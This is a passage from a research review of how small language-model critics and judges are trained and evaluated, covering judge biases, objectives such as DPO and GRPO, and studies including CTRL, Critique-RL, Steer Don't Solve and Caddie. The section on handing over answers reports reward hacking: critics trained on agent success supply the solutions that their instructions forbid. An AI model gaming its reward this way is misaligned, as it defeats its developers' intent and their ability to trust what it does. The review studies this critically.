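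Formatting can help a reader, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four strongly biased models preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The effect of length was less uniform. Three models favoured longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. The order of the answers hardly mattered.

Fine-tuning on critiques also teaches a model to follow the expected format, so a trained critic could score higher with a judge model without finding more flaws. GPT-4's ratings of Shepherd may contain some of this bias, although human raters also rated Shepherd about as highly as ChatGPT.

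### Revisions that need no critic

A text often improves when a model rewrites it, even without a critique. Kim and colleagues measured how much of a critic's apparent benefit comes from this. They used 8-billion-parameter models as both the reviser and the trained critic. They rewarded the critic when its critique named a real weakness, the reviser followed the critique, and that aspect of the text improved. The same reviser then rewrote the same first drafts with different kinds of feedback. The first drafts scored an average of 72.33.

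| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120B, prompted | +1.49 |
| Critique from the trained critic | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain with the trained critic remained when the reviser had no critique. The mismatched critiques came from the same critic and had the same style, but they helped less than no critique. The trained critic's advantage therefore depended on the content of its critiques of the particular text.

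This control strengthens the case for training. The reviser gained 0.97 points without feedback. Beyond that, the trained critic contributed 1.81 points and the prompted model, with fifteen times as many parameters, only 0.52. The control therefore raises the ratio of the trained critic's contribution to the larger model's from about two to one to about three and a half to one.

However, a critic can be more useful to this reviser without being better at finding flaws. Kim and colleagues trained their critic for this reviser but did not train the larger model for it. In a further experiment, they used critics to create training data for the 8-billion-parameter model. That model's score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it and by 2.29 points with a critic trained for a smaller Llama model, although both critics started from the same base model.

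One example shows how a more demanding critique can be less useful. For a martial-arts story, a prompted 32-billion-parameter critic suggested reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested smaller changes, such as adding a former rival. A judge model rated the larger critic's advice higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser carried out much less of it. A person revising the story might have preferred the more ambitious advice.

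The comparison also leaves out the untrained 8-billion-parameter model as a critic of these drafts. The trained critic clearly beat a larger prompted model, but without that baseline, it is unknown how much of its 1.81 points came from training.

Tests of code critics also need a control for retrying, because a generator may succeed on a second try by luck. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared giving small code models feedback with letting them write new solutions without it, using the same number of attempts. Feedback containing facts from running the code did no better than the blind attempts. That feedback came from a program rather than a critic, but critiques need the same comparison. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) points out that well-known work on self-repair also lacked placebo feedback, which has the form of real feedback without the relevant content.

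### Small models without critique training

A trained small model that matches a large one had little to learn if ordinary small models already judge almost as well as large ones. Naik and colleagues tested how close small models come to large ones when judging olympiad proofs without a reference solution. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller open models scored lower mostly because they accepted flawed proofs. They were also up to 25% less consistent when judging the same proof three times.

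Naik and colleagues found two common causes of the missed errors. A judge would repeat the proof's faulty argument and approve it, or would silently supply a missing step and treat the proof as complete. One of their prompts uses this second habit by telling the judge to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair.

The researchers used Claude Code to search for further prompts, such as one that checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises and one that looks for counterexamples to stated lemmas. With twelve such prompts, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the error in nearly all of 140 flawed proofs at least once. Even the 20-billion-parameter version flagged 137 of them. The models evidently had most of the necessary mathematical ability already. But with some of these prompts, they rejected more than a third of the correct proofs, so a judge that accepted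 every reported error would be useless.

A second search produced the combination of twelve prompt calls, which raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1% and let some of them match the leading commercial models. The method left the models' parameters unchanged, but it learned from labelled data. The search used 200 graded proofs, and another 400 were used to choose the final combination. These 600 proofs are about a third as many as the Open Proof Corpus judge was trained on. Each verdict also takes twelve calls instead of one.

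In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave model judges a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with human grades on 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human grade 87.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.0%, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grading all the proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

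A tie in a small sample can hide a real difference, so Grayzel tested for non-inferiority. A cheap judge passed if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the expensive judge lay entirely above −5 points. GPT-OSS-120B passed against Claude, with an interval from −2 to +6 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also passed. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 failed, with an interval from −9.5 to −3 points.

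The 5-point margin is fairly generous. A judge that failed every proof would reach 71.5% agreement, 14 points below Claude, so a judge could lose up to a third of Claude's advantage over that baseline and stay within the margin. The commercial models also stayed ahead when Grayzel compared the judges' scores with the full human scale from 0 to 7, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. A model with 120 billion parameters is cheap to run but not small, so the result is better evidence about price than about scale.

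Grayzel suggests that the reference solution closed the gap Naik and colleagues found. That is plausible, but the official solutions hardly helped most judges of the Open Proof Corpus. The two comparisons also used partly different models and different standards for a passing proof.

Much smaller models can do well if the task is easy enough. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used 16 models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and no special training. The best, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, correctly judged 89.55% of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, reached 88.22%.

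However, each judge received the reference answer, and Phi-4 did best when it was told to look only at the final answer and had room for only a one-word verdict. This is closer to comparing two answers than to criticising one. Many of the answers were also correct, so accepting every answer to the grade-school mathematics questions would have given about 89% accuracy. Laddha and colleagues included no commercial models, so they didn't test whether small judges match them, though they conclude that reliable evaluation doesn't need a commercial model.

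The ranking changed when the judges had to score whole conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, and its scores correlated at only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. That training was not specific to critique, but it seems to have helped with a task where no reference answer determined the verdict.

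These results make it harder to attribute a matching score to critique training. The Open Proof Corpus judge scored 13 points higher than its base model, but both were tested with a single set of written grading rules. If better prompts had raised the base model's score by 9 points, as they did for some other models, the trained judge would lead by only about 4. Better prompts might also have raised the trained judge's score, which would leave a larger gap.

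The strongest evidence that training adds to critique ability comes from the judge Kong and colleagues trained from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The table shows the share of valid proofs each judge accepted and the share of invalid proofs it rejected in a set of 94 held-out proofs, counting only verdicts.

| Judge | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
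| Same model after training, one pass | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Same model after training, eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

With eight passes, the judge accepts a proof only if every pass accepts it. Even with one pass, the judge accepted more valid proofs and rejected more invalid ones after training. Greater strictness alone would have made it accept fewer valid proofs, so training improved its ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. However, the sample is small, and although the held-out proofs were not in the training data, the problems they address may have been.

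The single-pass judge's lead over GPT-5.5 comes entirely from accepting more valid proofs, since GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the invalid ones. On the full set of 888 proofs, Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. The trained judge had learned roughly what these experts tolerate from about 2,000 of their annotations. Some of its lead may therefore come from learning the experts' grading standard, which a few well-chosen examples in the prompt might also have conveyed to GPT-5.5.

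## Learning from a teacher's critiques or from results

A critic can learn by copying a larger model's critiques, or by writing its own and finding out which ones work. Copying can at most make a small critic as good as the large model it learns from. Learning from results doesn't impose that limit, so a small critic might overtake a large one. That depends on what the small critic can discover for itself, and the skill it discovers may not be criticism.

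### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a critic's parameters to raise the value of a formula called the objective. Below, z is everything the critic reads (such as a question and an answer), c is a critique, and π(c|z) is the probability that the critic writes c after reading z.

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average of

log π(c*|z)

over the training examples, where c* is the critique that the teacher wrote. A critique's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the critic improves its score by making each of the teacher's tokens more likely. The formula takes no account of whether the critique is true or useful. When Gandhi and colleagues trained their coding critics, they kept the teacher's critiques whether or not the coding agent went on to solve the task, because they thought success depended more on the agent than on the critic.

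Direct preference optimization compares a better critique c⁺ with a worse one c⁻ and maximises the average of

log σ(β × [log(π(c⁺|z) / π₀(c⁺|z)) − log(π(c⁻|z) / π₀(c⁻|z))]).

Here π₀ gives the probabilities from before this stage of training, so each ratio measures how much training has changed a critique's probability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a positive number, and a larger β keeps the critic closer to its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better critique and halves that of the worse one, σ gives 0.8.

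Group-relative reinforcement learning, the method behind the Open Proof Corpus judge, needs no example critiques. Each critique i in a group written for the same z receives a reward R_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then maximises the average, over all tokens in the group, of

min[ρ × A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × A_i].

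The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the critic wrote the group of critiques. The clip function keeps ρ between two limits, for example 0.8 and 1.28. With those limits, raising the probability of a token in a good critique by more than 28% brings no further gain, which limits how much a single batch can change the critic. Some versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. CriticGPT's RLHF also rewarded the critic's own attempts, but the reward came from a model that predicted people's rankings.

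### Where each kind of training stops

The average that supervised fine-tuning maximises can also be written as

−H − D,

where H measures how varied the teacher's critiques are and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the critic's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training can't change H, so the best possible result is D = 0, when the critic writes every critique exactly as often as the teacher does. If two thirds of the teacher's critiques give good advice, so do two thirds of a perfect copy's.

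A small model usually doesn't learn to match its teacher fully. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even with a flawless teacher, a student can give some probability to answers the teacher would never write, and these may be wrong. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves that moving toward a better teacher can even make a student worse for a time. For instance, a teacher might tell a coding agent to rewrite a function and give it an explanation of how to do so. A student that has learned to give the instruction but not the explanation could do more harm than one that says nothing.

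*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which imitation stops too early. An advisor repeatedly chooses between two pieces of advice. In some situations the first piece succeeds more often, and in others the choice makes no difference. After a failure, the advisor learns from a teacher's correction. The teacher is a copy of the advisor that has seen how the task turned out. Suppose the teacher favours the better advice by 80 to 20 where the choice matters and has no preference where it doesn't.

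Agrawal and colleagues prove that learning settles where the advisor's log odds equal the average log odds in the corrections. If both kinds of correction are equally common at that point, the average is (log 4 + log 1) / 2 = log 2, so the advisor gives the better advice only two thirds of the time. Training on a reward for success has no such stopping point here, because a stronger preference for the better advice always raises the success rate.

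A developer can get around the limit of imitation by dropping the teacher's worse critiques, as Lan and colleagues did when they kept only preference pairs in which the better critique led to better revisions. But with this filter, the model is already learning partly from results. Preference training also depends less on the teacher's ability than copying does, because a judge model may recognise a better critique than it could write.

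Learning from results has different limits. The critic learns nothing from a group of critiques that all fail, so the base model must already write a helpful critique sometimes. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a teacher can pass on knowledge and ways of reasoning that students don't learn from outcome rewards alone. The two signals can also be combined. When Agrawal and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter advisors for Gemini and Claude, adding selected corrections to a reward for success raised scores on a test of using software functions by 4.2 to 6.4 points.

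### CTRL and the reward for a successful revision

A program can check whether a revision to code worked. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used 18,820 programming problems with tests to train a critic called CTRL from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. In the first stage, the model wrote critiques while it could see the test results, then learned by supervised fine-tuning to write the same critiques without them. In the second stage, it wrote eight critiques of each solution, and a frozen copy of the original model used each critique to revise the solution. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised code passed every test and 0 otherwise.

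The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, in percent of all problems.

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| CTRL after supervised fine-tuning | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
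| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained, with test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning didn't improve the final result, because the critic repaired more wrong solutions but also spoiled more correct ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by 3.4 points, about two thirds of it from spoiling fewer correct solutions. This was also CTRL's advantage over GPT-4o, whose critiques repaired slightly more solutions but spoiled more than twice as many. The fully trained critic helped as much without test results as its untrained base model did with them.

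Supervised fine-tuning raised the F1 score for verdicts, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, from 61.2% to 68.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1%, so this second stage mainly improved the advice. It also had the side effect of making more solutions time out, which the reward didn't discourage. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.6% of the solutions revised with CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

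CTRL's critiques had mixed results with GPT-4o, a stronger generator it hadn't trained with. On CodeContests, they raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.6% to 23.0%, compared with 21.0% when GPT-4o used its own critiques. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.4% of problems with CTRL's critiques, 34.8% with its own and 35.4% with those of the untrained Qwen model. When Xie and colleagues used CTRL to choose the better of two answers on a wide range of subjects, it was right 64.3% of the time, similar to stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

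CTRL is weak evidence that training can replace scale, because its critic isn't small. Before training, Xie and colleagues compared critics of three sizes, all of which could see the test results. Relative to no revision, critiques from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the success rate by 14% on average, while those from the 32-billion-parameter model raised it by 16%. Because of this difference, they trained only the largest model.

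### Critique-RL and the verdict that revision leaves out

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained smaller critics, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They found that a reward based only on the revised answer can leave a critic's verdicts poor. In early experiments they tried three such rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise
- the same reward minus 1 if the first answer was already right
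- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so it seldom spoiled a right answer but also fixed few wrong ones. They had similar effects because the correctness of the first answer is the same for every critique of it, so subtracting it doesn't change which critiques do better than others. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, and it led the generator to change correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind.

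A critic can do fairly well under the first reward by approving almost everything. Approving a correct answer usually keeps it correct, and missing an error in a wrong answer loses little reward because the revision would often have failed anyway.

Critique-RL therefore rewards the verdict directly. In Stage I, the critic earns r_verdict = 1 if it correctly judges the answer to be right or wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. In Stage II, training maximises the average of

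r_revision + β₁ × r_verdict − β₂ × D,

where r_revision is 1 if the revised answer is right, D measures how far the critic has moved from the Stage I critic, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights. The table gives results in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Generator and critic start from the same Qwen2.5 base model.

| Critic | 3B: right after revision | 3B: right verdicts | 7B: right after revision | 7B: right verdicts |
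|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 36.9 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| CTRL's method | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The verdict reward had a large effect on verdicts and a smaller one on revised answers. Two separate stages may not be essential. Without Stage I, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were correct 79.7% of the time, and 47.6% of the revised answers were correct, only a point below the full method. With Stage I alone, 78.7% of verdicts were correct, but the share of correct revised answers fell to 45.9%. A critic thus needs some reward for useful advice as well as for correct verdicts.

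Critique-RL's training carried over better to easy new problems than to hard ones. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 83.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. On TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, science and finance, it raised accuracy only from 19.4% to 21.4%.

The 7-billion-parameter critic was also less useful to a much larger generator. When it judged answers from Qwen2.5-72B on 500 MATH problems, 89.2% of its verdicts were right, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%, a net correction of about 6% of its errors. Learning to recognise a stronger model's errors was apparently easier than learning to help correct them.

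### Steer, Don't Solve and the limits of imitation

In both studies, the example critiques came from models no larger than the critic, so neither tests how much a small critic can learn from a much stronger teacher. Gandhi and colleagues' *Steer, Don't Solve* tests this with critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters that learned from Claude Opus 4.6. Only the smaller critic also had preference training. The table shows the percentage of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified that each of two agents solved.

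| Critic | Qwen3-32B as agent | GPT-OSS-120B as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 10.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | 11.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after preference training | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 13.8 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 26.8 | – |

With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the teacher added 18.0 points and the fully trained critic added 5.6, about 31% as much. A quarter of those 5.6 points came from adding an untrained critic. The trained critic was so far below its teacher that the theoretical limit on imitation hardly mattered. It was more likely limited by how much of the teacher's skill it could learn.

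Training made much more difference with GPT-OSS-120B. The untrained critic lowered this agent's success rate by 3.6 points and the trained one raised it by 14.4, a difference of 18 points. A small critic can be very useful to an agent thirty times its size. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test Claude as a critic for this agent, so the result doesn't show that the small critic matches a large one.

Some of the gains may not depend on finding errors. Another agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, submitted its work in only 36% of runs without a critic, but in 79% with the trained 4-billion-parameter critic. The critic is instructed to recommend submitting once an agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, which a timer could also do. More frequent submission doesn't explain the gain with Qwen3-32B, which submitted its work slightly less often with the trained critic.

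Much of the critics' improvement was in form. The share of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs that followed the required format rose from 43.4% to 85.8%, and the share containing invented commands fell from 19.3% to zero. The critics also learned to sort errors much as Claude did, with an average F1 of 0.74 across the error categories. The largest gap was in their advice. After supervised fine-tuning, only 29% of the student's critiques were both correct and specific, while 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

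Preference training was meant to close this gap. With Qwen3-32B, it added 3.0 points, more than the 1.2 that copying the teacher had added to the untrained critic. But with GPT-OSS-120B, copying added 14.4 points and preference training added 3.6.

Even high-level advice could help a stuck agent recover. In one task, the agent kept running a command meant to insert a method into a file, but each run inserted several copies. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file another way, and ten steps later the agent submitted a correct solution. In another task, the critic gave much the same advice 13 times, and the agent stopped acting on it.

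With Claude's critiques, Qwen3-32B's success rate was 40.6% when Claude could suggest concrete code and 26.8% when it could give only high-level advice. Much of this difference came from backseat driving, in which the agent copies the critic's code. With high-level advice, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from Claude in only one of the 50 sampled tasks. The 8-billion-parameter student gained nothing from learning detailed critiques, reaching 12.6% with them and 13.8% with high-level ones. A critic has to be able to write correct code to suggest it, and imitation didn't give the small model that ability.

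The critics' skill carried over to agents and programming languages absent from their training data. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained only on the work of one agent, CWM-32B, raised the success rates of the two Qwen agents by 2.6 and 3.6 points. On 300 tasks in languages other than Python, the 8-billion-parameter critic raised one agent from 9.7% to 11.7% and the other from 1.3% to 3.3%. Each of these gains is only six tasks, and there was no untrained critic for comparison.

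### Caddie and the reward for the agent's success

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic without a teacher or example critiques. Their method, Caddie, pauses an agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 critiques of its work so far. The agent then continues from that point once with each critique, and the critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Both agent and critic start as Qwen3-4B, but only the critic is trained. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

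Polezhaev and colleagues trained separate critics for three settings. In two of them, the agent answers MuSiQue questions, which require combining two to four facts, by searching either 20 supplied passages or all of Wikipedia. In the third, ALFWorld, it does household tasks in a text game. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
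|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

With supplied passages and in ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter critic clearly beat Kimi K3, a far larger model from Moonshot AI. Outcome rewards in principle allow a small critic to surpass a large one in this way. With Wikipedia, its lead was less than two points and within the margin of error.

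The critics trained on MuSiQue also helped larger agents that they had not trained with.

| Agent | Supplied passages, no critic | Supplied passages, Kimi K3 | Supplied passages, Caddie | Wikipedia, no critic | Wikipedia, Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 |

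Kimi K3's low scores may reflect unfamiliar test conditions more than a weakness at finding errors. As an agent, it scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and lower still when given its own critiques. The scoring accepted only answers that matched a reference almost word for word, and the agent's whole record had to fit into 8,192 tokens. A critic rewarded for success could learn to work within these rules, but Kimi K3 had only a prompt.

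Polezhaev and colleagues then used the two MuSiQue critics on other kinds of tasks without further training. DeepDive's questions require searching the web, and the retail and airline tasks from τ³ simulate customer service. These are the results in percent with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent.

| Critic | DeepDive | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 41.8 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
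| Agent-RRM | 48.4 | 44.1 | 49.4 |
| Caddie, trained with supplied passages | 44.5 | 59.1 | 75.6 |
| Caddie, trained with Wikipedia | 49.8 | 58.1 | 78.1 |

The critic trained with supplied passages made the agent worse on DeepDive. Kimi K3 was the best critic on the retail tasks. The Wikipedia-trained critic improved the agent's results on all three sets of tasks, though by only one point on DeepDive. It helped the smaller Qwen3-4B agent more on DeepDive, raising its success rate from 27.0% to 34.4%.

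The best advice depended on the agent. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop searching too early and gained most from suggestions for further searches, while Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from advice to give its answer. A critic that has learned to correct one agent's habits can therefore mislead a different agent.

### Why one small critic overtook a large one

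Some direct evidence suggests that the training signal explains part of the difference between Gandhi and colleagues' critics and Caddie's, but it may not explain all of it. Agent-RRM learned from critiques and scores generated by a teacher model, and with Qwen3.8-27B it did much worse than the Caddie critics on the customer-service tasks. But its developers had trained it to assess finished attempts, not to give advice partway through. In the CTRL and Critique-RL experiments, critics also improved when imitation was followed by training with rewards for results, although some of that improvement could have come from the additional training.

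The tasks were also very different. A question with supplied passages requires little outside knowledge, because the critic can read what the agent has found and notice that a fact is missing. To see why a change to a large software project is failing, the critic needs to know a great deal about programming, and the knowledge that gives Claude its advantage there is hard to acquire by trial and error. Caddie's results fit this explanation, since its lead over Kimi K3 shrank from 18 points to two when the agent had to search Wikipedia.

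*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from advisors trained with outcome rewards in several fields. On tax calculations, an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, and a trained one raised it to 76.8%. The same trained advisor raised the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 cases. On coding tasks, however, a trained advisor left Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate unchanged at 61.2%, while cutting the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4. An untrained advisor cut the average to 13.7 steps but lowered the success rate to 52.6%.

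That coding result suggests that an advisor trained with outcome rewards doesn't always help an agent solve more problems than the agent solves alone. But it doesn't fairly test whether outcome rewards could have produced a better critic than imitating Claude did, because Asawa and colleagues also rewarded speed and left the hardest problems out of the training. A fair test would train the same small model once by imitation and once with outcome rewards, for the same agent and tasks, and compare both versions with the teacher.

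Gains can also shrink when the stronger model already has the knowledge the weaker one lacks. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, Asawa and colleagues' advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. It raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8.

### Criticising or handing over the answer

A critic rewarded for the agent's success can earn the reward without criticising, by solving the task and telling the agent what to do. Suppose the agent tries a problem five times with each of three critiques. It succeeds three times with general advice, five times with a complete correct solution that it copies, and never with a complete wrong solution. The rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0, so the normalised advantages are about +0.16, +1.14 and −1.30. Training therefore reinforces the useful advice only slightly and strongly favours handing over a correct solution.

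When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on mathematics problems, the critics increasingly supplied solutions for the agent to follow after a few hundred training steps. They consider the method better suited to tasks in which the agent must gather information, because the critic can't give the whole answer in advance. But they acknowledge that critics can still supply solutions when the agent uses tools, because once the agent has found the right passages, the critic can read them and work out the answer too.

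The critic's instructions forbid it to answer the question or carry out the task, but in several of the published examples from other tasks, it told the agent to return a particular paper title as the final answer or to call a particular function with an exact item number. Polezhaev and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the critic's successes, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Such advice is sometimes also valid criticism. If an agent has found the answer and keeps searching, telling it to stop and answer corrects a real mistake.

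One experiment helps to separate the two skills. Polezhaev and colleagues first trained the Qwen3-4B agent itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving.

| Agent and critic (MuSiQue, supplied passages) | Success |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent, no critic | 21.6% |
| Untrained agent with the critic trained for it | 46.9% |
| Trained agent, no critic | 49.7% |
| Trained agent with the critic trained for the untrained agent | 51.7% |
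| Trained agent with a critic trained for it | 63.6% |

Training the agent helped slightly more than giving it a trained critic. Once the agent was trained, adding the original critic gained only two points, which could be chance. Most of that critic's value therefore seems to have come from skill at the task, which the agent could learn itself.

The 13.9-point gain from the new critic is harder to explain this way, because more training had stopped helping the agent. The critic may have learned to catch the mistakes that the trained agent still made. It may also have provided more room to reason, since during training the agent could write at most 128 tokens per response and the critic could write 512. Polezhaev and colleagues don't report how well the new critic answers the questions alone, which would show how much of the 63.6% it could achieve without the agent.

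The comparison came out differently in mathematics. Xi and colleagues started with generators trained on the same worked solutions. Training a 7-billion-parameter generator further, directly, gave 49.8% accuracy on MATH, while using a Critique-RL critic with a generator that had no further training gave 58.4%. But training a single model to correct its own answers gave 56.5%, so most of the advantage came from having a second attempt, and a separate critic added 1.9 points. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of a sample of the critic's successful critiques as high quality, but a critique that contains the full solution could also get that rating.

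Developers can only partly discourage critics from handing over answers. CTRL's instructions forbid direct solutions, but in one published example the critic names a suitable data structure and lists the steps for using it, leaving the generator to write the code. Gandhi and colleagues' rule against technical suggestions almost eliminated copying from Claude, but it also lowered the agent's success rate by 14 points.

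Someone who has to judge an answer needs an explanation of what is wrong with it. A second answer alone leaves them with two answers to check, although it may be enough for someone who only wants the task done. A critic that helps mainly by solving the task is also limited by how well it can solve it, so a developer would again need a more capable model to improve the critic further.

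## When the subject or task differs from the training data

Most of the trained critics described so far did well on material like their training data. A developer with a judge of school-level proofs will also want to use it on university mathematics, and someone with a good judge of chatbot answers may want it to check legal advice. Critique training should help with these new uses if it teaches a general skill of finding flaws, but much of the benefit will be lost if it teaches patterns specific to one dataset.

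A judge model's task may differ from its training data slightly, as with new proofs in a familiar subject, or greatly, as with an entirely new subject. The judge may also face a new language or a new format, such as choosing between two answers instead of scoring one. In each case, a trained critic can still beat its base model but fall behind a large general model that it matched on familiar material. Training would then still be useful, but it would no longer make up for the critic's smaller size. Nearly all the evidence comes from judge models that return a verdict or a score.

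### New proofs in the same subject

Dekoninck and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter proof judge mainly on high-school competition problems, then tested it on 560 proofs of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Because of a bug, 5% of the training data consisted of undergraduate problems, so this kind of material was not entirely new to the judge. The table compares the judge's single-pass accuracy, in percent, on the Putnam proofs and on the original test.

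| Judge model | Original test | Putnam proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| **Trained 8B judge** | **83.8** | **75.0** |
| Its base model | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 70.9 |

On Putnam proofs, the gain from training shrank from 13.1 points to 2.9, or from 16.8 to 4.6 with majority voting. Dekoninck and colleagues call the remaining gain notable, but it is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of more than 3 points. The judge also fell behind R1, which it had beaten on the original test, and further behind GPT-5. It still matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because Gemini did much worse on these proofs.

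The gain may have been smaller because errors were rarer. Only 36% of the proofs in the original test were correct, compared with almost 83% of Gemini's own proofs of the Putnam problems. A judge that had learned to expect frequent errors would reject too many good proofs, but we can't tell from the overall accuracy whether this happened.

Yang and colleagues, who trained the ProofVerifier models, compared their smallest judge with this one. Both start from the same base model, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. The scores are again accuracy in percent.

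| Judge model | ProofVerifier test | Open Proof Corpus test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 8B base model | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Corpus-trained 8B judge | 64.6 | **82.0** |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| ProofVerifier-32B | **82.4** | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 74.5 | 82.7 |

Each 8-billion-parameter judge scores highest on the test that resembles its own training data. But ProofVerifier-8B beats the base model on both tests, while the corpus-trained judge scores 7 points below the base model on the ProofVerifier test. Averaged over the two tests, ProofVerifier-8B scores 76.2%, the corpus-trained judge 73.3% and the base model 71.2%.

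Yang and colleagues built one of the two tests, so the average somewhat favours their model. The two projects may also use different standards for a correct proof. In the corpus, a proof with a minor error still counts as correct, but Yang and colleagues instructed their labelling models to reject any proof with a calculation error or a final answer that could be simplified further. If their human annotators were similarly strict, the corpus-trained judge would lose points for applying the more lenient standard it had learned.

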